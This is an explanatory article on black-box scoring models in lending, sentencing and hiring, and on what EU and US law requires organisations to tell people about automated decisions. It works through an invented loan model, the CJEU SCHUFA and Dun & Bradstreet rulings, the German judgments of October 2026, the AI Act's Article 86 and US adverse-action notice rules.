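# Black-box AI in high-stakes decisions: interpretable models, explanations, audits and certificates as answers to the legal demand for reasons

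## What is a black-box model, and what are the alternatives to it?

A black-box model is a statistical model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Lenders use statistical models to decide who gets credit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, employers to sort job applicants, and public bodies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Some of these systems have gone badly wrong. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists welfare-fraud detection systems in Amsterdam and the United Kingdom, a system that wrongly flagged families in Japan for child-abuse investigations, and one that denied food subsidies to poor residents of the Indian state of Telangana. People affected by such decisions want to know the reasons for them, and European and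 American law increasingly entitles them to an explanation, which an organisation will have trouble giving if it cannot follow its own model.

### From features to a decision

A model of this kind takes in features, which are facts about a person such as income or payment history, and returns a score. In lending, the score typically estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, writes the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y (here, repayment) among people whose features X take the values x. The chapter compares this to a lookup table that lists the share of people who repay for each combination of features. A score of 0.60 therefore means that about 60 in 100 people with these features repay, but it does not show which 60.

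The score becomes a decision only when somebody chooses a threshold, the value that separates a yes from a no. Google's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive page built on simulated loans, shows the trade-off. The bank lends to many people who default if the threshold is low, and turns away many who would have repaid if it is high. In Google's example, a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. If p is the chance of repayment, the bank can expect to make 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars on a loan, which is more than zero only when p is above 0.7. A bank that wanted the most correct predictions would lend to anyone whose p is above 0.5.

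The lender therefore sets the threshold according to its costs and aims, and can refuse people who are more likely than not to repay. An explanation that covers only the score omits the threshold, which also determined the refusal.

### An invented loan decision

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a low income, has missed a payment, and has made many recent applications for credit. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 0.78, which is the break-even point if it earns $220 on a repaid loan and loses $780 on a default. The example and its numbers are invented.

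| Low income | Missed payment | Many recent credit applications | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.94 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 0.88 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 0.80 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0.90 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 0.76 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 0.82 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 0.66 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.60 | refuse |

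The applicant has all three features, scores 0.60 and gets a refusal.

The table's eight rows are the entire model, and anyone can check them. The lender refuses exactly those people who have missed a payment and also have a low income or many recent applications. The table also shows that the effect of one feature depends on the others. Many recent applications lower the estimate by 0.04 for a person with nothing else against them (from 0.94 to 0.90), and by 0.14 for a person who has missed a payment (from 0.80 to 0.66). A scheme that subtracted a fixed number of points for each feature could not reproduce this table. Even with the whole model visible, there is more than one correct answer to how much a person's recent applications counted.

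A real model has too many combinations of feature values to list in a table. Twenty yes/no features already make more than a million, and a feature like income takes many more than two values. As *Classification* points out, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so a lender will not have enough past customers to fill every row. Instead of filling in a table, a learning algorithm searches for a formula that fits past cases with known outcomes and, with luck, new people as well. People can read some of these formulas but not others.

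### Complexity and secrecy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) names two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that is proprietary. Some models are both.

Neural networks are the usual example of complexity. A network has layers of small units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on past cases. Every step is plain arithmetic, but there are thousands of weights or many more, and they act on each other's results. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators published by the Bank for International Settlements, contrasts this complexity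 with linear regression, where the mathematical relationship shows how each input leads to the output. Large language models have billions of parameters and also choose each next word partly by a random draw, so the same input can produce different outputs.

Access to a model does not necessarily remove this sort of opacity. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of its learning, meaning how the weights came to be what they are. The designers have full access to the training process but may still not understand it, in part because small differences in the starting weights or the training data can lead to quite different results. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. A refused applicant cares mainly about the prediction, but access may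 not explain that either. A lender could publish all the weights of a large network without helping its customers understand its decisions.

A model can also be a black box because it is secret. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate from more than 130 factors whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and according to Rudin its documentation indicates that people could understand it if the company did not treat it as a trade secret. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error (about 73% with 130 independent entries). A defendant who cannot see how COMPAS combines the entries has no good way to tell whether a particular error affected the estimate.

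Outsiders at least know which features a complicated but public model uses and what form it takes, so they can start analysing its parts. They may not even be able to run test cases on a model that is simple but secret. If the invented lender allowed it, an outsider could work out its model by submitting eight made-up applications. Rudin notes that because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a simple model, a company that profits from keeping its model secret has a reason to make it complicated.

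Technical illiteracy is arguably a third source of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on opacity in scientific research, notes that Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis listed it alongside complexity and secrecy. It depends more on the reader than on the model, but it matters for anyone who is owed reasons, because a regression equation that a statistician reads at a glance may be as opaque to a loan applicant as a neural network.

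### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Douglas gives the example of a decision tree for loans, a branching series of questions about income, employment, credit history and the amount requested, which anyone can trace from the first question to the decision. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, sums up the approaches as two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", and adds that the line between them is not absolute.

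With an interpretable model, a person can read the computation that produced the decision. A post-hoc explanation is a second computation, and it can differ from the first. One common type is a simpler model that imitates the black box. For the invented lender, the imitation might be a single rule: refuse anyone who has missed a payment. This rule matches the lender's decision in seven of the eight rows, including the applicant's. But it would refuse a person whose only problem is a missed payment, while the lender would approve that person at 0.80. The applicant also couldn't learn from the rule that the missed payment led to refusal only in combination with something else.

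Interpretability comes in degrees. Rudin holds that it has no all-purpose definition, because what people can follow depends on the field. For tables of data, she often looks for models with few terms because, she argues, people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that when a supervisor asks whether a model is explainable, the answer will quite often be "yes, to a certain extent".

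The terms in this field are used inconsistently, which causes confusion when people read laws and sales brochures. Policy documents mostly use "explainability" and academic papers "interpretability". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model arrived at an output and "explainability" for why it produced that output, but note that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the terms the other way round. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies, uses "explainability" to cover both interpretable models and post-hoc methods. A vendor that promises "explainable AI" could mean an interpretable model or a post-hoc method.

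Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, and a local explanation accounts for one output. For the invented lender, the rule about missed payments combined with low income or many applications is global. The statement that, without the missed payment, this applicant would have scored 0.82 and got the loan is local. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers. That seems to match what each group usually asks for, though a customer who suspects that the lender treats everyone like her unfairly will also need information about those other applicants.

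Even a long interpretable model can serve both purposes. Rudin describes a credit model made of alternative grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model might contain hundreds of grounds, but any one that applies is enough for a refusal, so the lender has to show the customer only that one.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

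Who can explain a decision depends on who holds the information about the model, and the organisation that makes the decision often did not build the model. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the two roles provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both. The Act does not define "affected person", but the meaning is clear from Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, which concerns people subject to a decision that a deployer bases on a system's output.

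If the invented lender bought its model from a software company, the company is the provider, the lender is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person. The applicant will complain to the lender, which may know little more about the model than what is in the company's instructions for use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

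### Replace, explain, audit, certify

There are four main responses to an opaque model, and an organisation can combine them. They send information to different people.

The lender can replace the black box with an interpretable model, as Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions. Staff, regulators and applicants can then check a decision against the model, as long as the lender lets them see it. Even a simple model can be closed to outsiders, as COMPAS is.

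The lender can keep the black box and explain it from outside with a post-hoc method. The applicant receives a local explanation of the refusal, while the lender's staff and regulator may get a global explanation of the whole model.

The lender can submit its system to an audit, in which someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria, such as whether it refuses creditworthy people from one group more often than those from another. The findings go to the lender, to a regulator, or to the public if the auditor publishes them. They concern the system as a whole, so the applicant may learn nothing about her own case.

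Alternatively, the provider can have the system certified, which means obtaining a formal statement that it meets a published standard. The AI Act has a related procedure, called a conformity assessment, for high-risk systems, which face its strictest rules short of a ban. After the assessment, the provider attaches the same CE mark found on toys and kettles. Buyers and regulators can rely on the mark without seeing inside the model. The applicant can learn from it that the system passed, but not why she scored 0.60.

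## What does European law require people to be told?

A person in the European Union who wants reasons for an automated decision can turn to three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. A directive on consumer credit adds a right for loan applicants from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions, from hiring to welfare, although it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027. The three laws differ in which decisions they cover, who must explain them, and how much the explanation must reveal.

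### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone.

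Despite this restriction, an organisation may decide by machine alone if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review, so a decision is still covered if a clerk approves every score without reading it. If the clerk really weighs each case, Article 22 no longer applies, and the person affected may also lose the right to an explanation.

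Article 15(1)(h) gives people the right to ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it makes decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing means for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information earlier, around the time it obtains the data. Fines for breaking the rules on automated decisions can be large. Rijo links an €825 million fine against the ride-hailing company Uber to Article 22.

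### The dispute over a right to explanation

Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 of the GDPR contains the word "explanation", and lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation gives people a right to one. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not. They pointed out that the phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law but is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed including the phrase in the binding text, but the final Article 22 left it out.

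They also argued that Article 15(1)(h) requires only a general description of how the system works, because it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, the invented lender could tell its applicant that it looks at income, missed payments and recent credit applications, without saying how these produced her score of 0.60.

Critics of the narrow reading argued from the purpose of the right. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision under Article 22. A person can hardly contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on. The drafting history supported the narrow reading, but that reading left the right to contest with little practical value. The Court of Justice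 of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law is final, largely agreed with the critics in 2025. Before that, it had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it.

### Who decides, the bank or the credit bureau?

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, calculates scores from data about people's finances and sells them to banks, shops and phone companies. The commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts") (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks and SCHUFA used to send people back and forth. A customer who asked the bank about a refusal was told that the score came from SCHUFA. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied a probability and that the decision was the bank's.

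The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave the lender unfavourable information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as a trade secret. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, the lender would have had to explain a calculation it did not know, while SCHUFA, which did know it, would have had no duty to explain it to the customer.

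The ruling put credit bureaus under Article 22 and therefore under the duty to explain. It also created a problem of proof because, as Hubrig points out, a refused customer cannot see how the bank made its decision and so has no obvious way to show that the bank drew strongly on the score.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit bureau, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. When she asked the bureau about her score, it gave her one that showed excellent creditworthiness, which could not be what the phone company had seen (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025, *Explaining credit scores*). She complained to the data protection authority and then went to court. An Austrian court found that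 the bureau had broken the GDPR, but the court that had to enforce this finding did not know exactly what to order. It referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022 and received an answer three years later.

The Austrian court's technical expert had proposed a long list of disclosures:

- the personal data behind each feature,
- how the model turns features into a score,
- the customer's own value for each feature, and
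- the ranges of raw data that lead to the same value.

For the invented lender, the last item would be the income below which it classes an applicant as low-income. The expert also wanted the bureau to list other people it had scored by the same rules. This would have let the customer compare her treatment with theirs, but it would also have exposed their data.

The CJEU requires an explanation that the customer can understand. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Langenbucher and Bauer report that a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough either. The court objected to the formula because customers could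 not follow it, regardless of whether it was secret. A lender therefore cannot comply by publishing the weights of its neural network.

This largely settled the old dispute. The customer is entitled to know how the bureau reached its result about her, so a general account of how credit scoring works is not enough. The word "actually" also matters because the bureau had shown the customer one score and apparently sent the phone company another.

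The CJEU also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the invented lender could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment.

It could also tell her, just as truthfully, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and fewer recent applications, which gives a score of 0.80. A lender that sends only the second statement leaves out the missed payment, although changing that alone would have been enough. Langenbucher and Bauer worry about this kind of selection. If only the company can generate counterfactuals, it can pick those that make its decisions look best, and people without access to the model will struggle to notice. They would give a neutral body direct access to the model and let it produce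 explanations in a standard form.

Langenbucher and Bauer interpret the court as saying that a counterfactual alone is transparent enough. But the press release says only that counterfactuals "could" be appropriate, and German judges have since asked for more. The phone company presumably turned away everyone below some minimum score, but the proceedings did not cover that threshold.

### Trade secrets

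Companies often answer requests for explanation by saying that their method is a trade secret. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company that believes this must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in knowing and decides how much the person receives. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. Member states may not have a rule that trade secrets normally override the request. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

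Langenbucher and Bauer think the ruling may still harm consumers, because experts can't turn a complex formula into something people can use, or help them sue, if the formula stays with the company. This is a little too pessimistic, since the secrecy procedure can bring the details before an authority or a judge, but only after someone has started a dispute. The judge then has to decide what to release, and nobody has to examine whether the model is any good.

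### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases about SCHUFA scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the court's reasons rejected its blanket trade secret defence. The first headlines presented the decision as a victory for the company, and *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) announced that the court had sided with the data collectors. Two days later, with the full reasons available, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) led with the defeat on secrecy.

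The claimants had each received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. It listed the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. The types include past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one man's letter. It listed two different probabilities that he would meet his obligations, 2.13% and 22.43%, both sent to the same bank, and did not explain the difference. It also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%.

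He sued to make SCHUFA explain how it had calculated his scores. The regional court in Chemnitz rejected this claim. The higher regional court in Dresden partly accepted it in October 2025. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score most strongly, though not the algorithm, and to explain how informative the score was. The Federal Court has now set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, so no claim to an explanation has been finally decided.

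The Dresden judges had wrongly thought that the right exists whether or not the score affected the claimant. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and significantly affects the person. The Federal Court accepted that SCHUFA makes an automated decision as soon as it calculates a score, even before sending it to anyone. But it held that the right exists only if a company relied mainly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

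This may rule out any right to an explanation of the base score, the number a consumer is most likely to look at. SCHUFA says it never sends that score to companies and calculates it only for the consumer's information. If the Dresden court finds this is true, the base score affects nobody in the legal sense, and SCHUFA does not have to explain it.

The court was more generous to claimants about proof. They still bear the burden, but need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA must produce evidence that casts doubt on that presumption. The Federal Court expressly rejected the stricter approach of six higher regional courts. It also rejected an argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness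 themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

If the right exists, SCHUFA's letters of 2023 were inadequate. According to Pfitzer's summary of the reasons, SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also address obvious inconsistencies, such as two very different scores for the same bank. It does not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step. The judges did not accept the general objection that this would reveal a trade secret, and referred to the balancing procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet*. Nicolas notes that the court in Dresden will decide how detailed the explanation has to be.

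A duty to state weights is easy to meet for a model that adds up points. It is harder when features interact, as they do in the invented lender's model, because no single weight for recent credit applications would be accurate for every applicant. A lender with such a model could state how much the feature counted for the individual applicant, which usually takes a post-hoc method, or switch to a model for which a list of weights is accurate. The judgments require neither, but they make switching more attractive.

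The Federal Court did, however, find two phrases in the Dresden orders too vague to enforce: the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and the score's "informative value". It will let the claimants rewrite their requests. Both phrases also appear in Blasek's (2025) conference slides summarising an earlier German credit-scoring bill that never became law. The judges added that the GDPR gives no right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A refused applicant can therefore use Article 15 to find out how SCHUFA weighed her missed payments, but not how often such scores are wrong.

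Hubrig objects that people now get the right to a full explanation only after they have suffered a loss. Someone who wants to check how SCHUFA scores her before she applies for a flat or a mortgage cannot demand one, and by the time she can, somebody else may have the flat. This criticism describes the result fairly, but the text of the GDPR gave the judges some support, since Article 15(1)(h) ties the compulsory explanation to decisions under Article 22. A broader right to look inside scoring systems in advance would probably require new legislation. German legislators have begun to act on scoring with a new section 37a of the federal data protection act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. SCHUFA replaced the disputed model during 2026.

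### Loan applicants and the consumer credit directive

Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives a consumer the right to ask the lender for an explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right does not depend on who relied on whose score, and it applies even if a person made the final decision after careful thought. The lender must also let the consumer express her point of view and, if she asks, review the assessment and the decision.

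The consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). The requirement to explain effects on the decision is an improvement for anyone refused because of a threshold. The invented lender would struggle to explain the effect of a score of 0.60 without mentioning that it requires 0.78. A lender that buys its scores will need enough information from the credit bureau to explain them.

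The directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 20 November 2025. The Bundestag's committee report on the German bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), dates from April 2026. The new rules apply to lenders from 20 November 2026, so courts have not had time to rule on what "comprehensible" means here.

Górski argues that the right to explanation includes a legal justification of the decision. A post-hoc method might attribute 40% of a loan refusal to the applicant's age of 55. That may be technically correct, but it does not tell her whether the lender was allowed to count her age against her. A legal justification could be checked against Article 18(3) of the directive, which limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate. However,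 the directive's wording on explanations concerns the logic and effects of the processing, and a court would be taking a considerable step if it read those words as a duty to justify the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies beyond credit, to decisions that a deployer bases on output from the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include systems for employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts. An affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

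| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on output from an Annex III high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful |
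| Does real human involvement end the right? | Usually yes | No | No |
| Who must explain? | Whoever takes the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The deployer |
| What must they explain? | Which personal data they used and how, according to the procedure actually applied | The assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the automated processing | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
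| From when? | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, but possibly unusable until 2 December 2027 |

An employer who rejects an applicant after reading both her CV and a software company's ranking probably owes her no explanation under the GDPR, since a human took part. Article 86 does require one, but it may be less detailed. The GDPR and the directive both refer to the "logic" of the processing, while Article 86 asks only for the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. The employer could arguably comply by telling her that the software ranked her 40th, that the employer interviewed the top 20, and that nobody looked further. She would then know the threshold, but not why she ranked 40th.

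Under its third paragraph, Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive takes precedence. This seems correct for ordinary consumer loans. But phone companies and landlords also use credit scores to decide whom to accept, and the directive covers those decisions only if credit is involved. If a human took part in the refusal, the GDPR may not provide a right to an explanation either, and Article 86 could then provide one.

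### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In the summer of 2026, the EU changed the AI Act's timetable with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the new dates. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of providers and deployers, will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027.

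Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover, so it appears that people have been able to use it since August 2026. But it gives them rights only against decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed first section of Chapter III. A deployer can therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

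The affected person can reasonably reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list anyone can already read, and that the EU legislators named the sections they wanted to postpone without including this right. But Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and without it nobody can say for certain which systems are exempt. The FPF timeline does not address the status of Article 86. The deployer's reading fits the structure of the Act slightly better, because "high-risk" is a legal status that Article 6 confers. The deployer's argument is weakest for systems that profile people, including credit scoring systems, because these can never be exempt.

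Even if a court sided with the affected person, the right would be hard to use at present. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and Article 13 will require providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output, but both articles are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until they apply, a rejected job applicant may not know there was a system to ask about, and an employer who wants to answer her may not be able to get the details from its supplier. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish its guidelines on classification.

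The delay does not affect the older rights under the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, shows that Article 2(7) still leaves the GDPR unaffected. Someone turned down by a fully automated system can use Article 15 of the GDPR today, whether or not the AI Act classifies that system as high-risk.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

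In November 2025, the Commission presented the AI Omnibus together with a proposal to amend the GDPR. Data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposal would reword it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

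The proposal would also let organisations refuse Article 15 requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This part is less prominent but could matter more to people who want reasons. A refused borrower usually wants an explanation to challenge the lender's decision, and some lenders would surely call that another purpose. Their case would be weak because the CJEU tied the explanation to the person's ability to challenge the decision, but the borrower might have to go to court to establish that.

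The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, it has allowed significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve especially sensitive data such as health records. Rijo, writing in October 2026, still described the original rules for the EU.

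## What does United States law require people to be told?

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 of the GDPR, and no federal law gives people a general right to the reasons for decisions about them. What people must be told depends on the sector. A lender must give reasons to anyone it refuses. The Constitution may require a public body to give reasons if it takes away someone's liberty or property. Federal law usually doesn't require a private employer to tell job applicants why it rejected them, whether a manager or a program made the choice. New York City requires employers to audit some hiring software for bias, but not to explain individual rejections. A Colorado law due to start on 1 January 2027 goes further and covers many of the same decisions as Article 86 of the AI Act.

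### The notice a refused borrower receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also entitled people to the reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing an account. Under Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender normally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. As Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains, the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

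*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes Regulation B's two examples of reasons that are not specific enough: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The invented lender therefore can't simply write that it refused her because her score of 0.60 is below the cutoff of 0.78.

The reasons must also be the principal ones. The CFPB sets no fixed number in its official commentary, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement quoted by Compliance Alliance, which advises banks.

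However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary allows "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short, but "number of accounts" could mean too many or too few.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a decision relies even partly on a credit bureau's report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that it also covers insurance and employment. The notice must name the bureau and tell the person of the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Since 2011 it must also state any credit score the company used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) included model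 notices that combine the contents required by the two laws. Under this rule, the Austrian customer in *Dun & Bradstreet* would have been entitled to the score the phone company actually used, without having to ask.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the notice to state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The lender has to explain a refusal even if it bought the score, so American borrowers avoid the dispute between German banks and SCHUFA over who must explain.

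### How a score becomes a list of reasons

A lender that buys a score usually receives a few reason codes with it. Each code stands for a stock phrase, such as "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", which the lender copies into the notice. A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up, so finding the codes takes only subtraction.

The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for identifying the principal reasons an applicant was denied credit. One compares her points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average. Suppose a scorecard gives her 20 points for payment history, 30 for income and 10 for recent credit applications, while people who only just passed average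 55, 40 and 25. Under the first method, her shortfalls are 35, 10 and 15, so the first reason is payment history and the second is recent credit applications.

The commentary also accepts any other method with substantially similar results. That is a workable test for scorecards, but the invented lender's model has no points for each factor. The lender could measure each feature's effect in at least two ways:

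| Feature | Fall in the score when added to a person with a clean record (0.94) | Rise in the score when removed from the applicant (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Low income | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Many recent credit applications | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The missed payment comes first in both columns, but low income is second in one and recent applications are second in the other. A lender that lists two reasons could therefore defend either notice. The difference matters to the applicant because she can probably stop applying for credit sooner than she can raise her income.

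### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B has an exception for models that the lender can't understand, as the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (May 2022). According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may break the law merely by using a model so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone. A footnote in the circular adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check how accurate they are, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

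A second circular, issued in September 2023, warned lenders not to treat the regulation's sample reasons as a complete checklist. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be a specific enough reason. The lender would have to give more detail about the purchases that counted against her.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center notes the withdrawal in its library entry for the 2022 circular. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that guidance that goes beyond a statute or regulation is unlawful, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens.

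The withdrawal did not change the statute. The act still requires a statement of reasons to give the specific reasons for the refusal, and courts can apply that requirement without a circular. Applicants can also sue lenders for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The 2022 circular followed almost directly from the statute, so its withdrawal gives lenders little additional legal freedom. They could more plausibly dispute how much detail the 2023 circular required. In both cases, they have less reason to expect the CFPB to take action against them.

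Regulation B's notice rules also appear to have remained in force into 2026. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changing the regulation's rules on discrimination, including those on policies that look neutral but disadvantage one group, but not its notice rules. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, an unofficial copy checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still contains the sample refusal forms.

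### A secret risk score at sentencing

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing a defendant.

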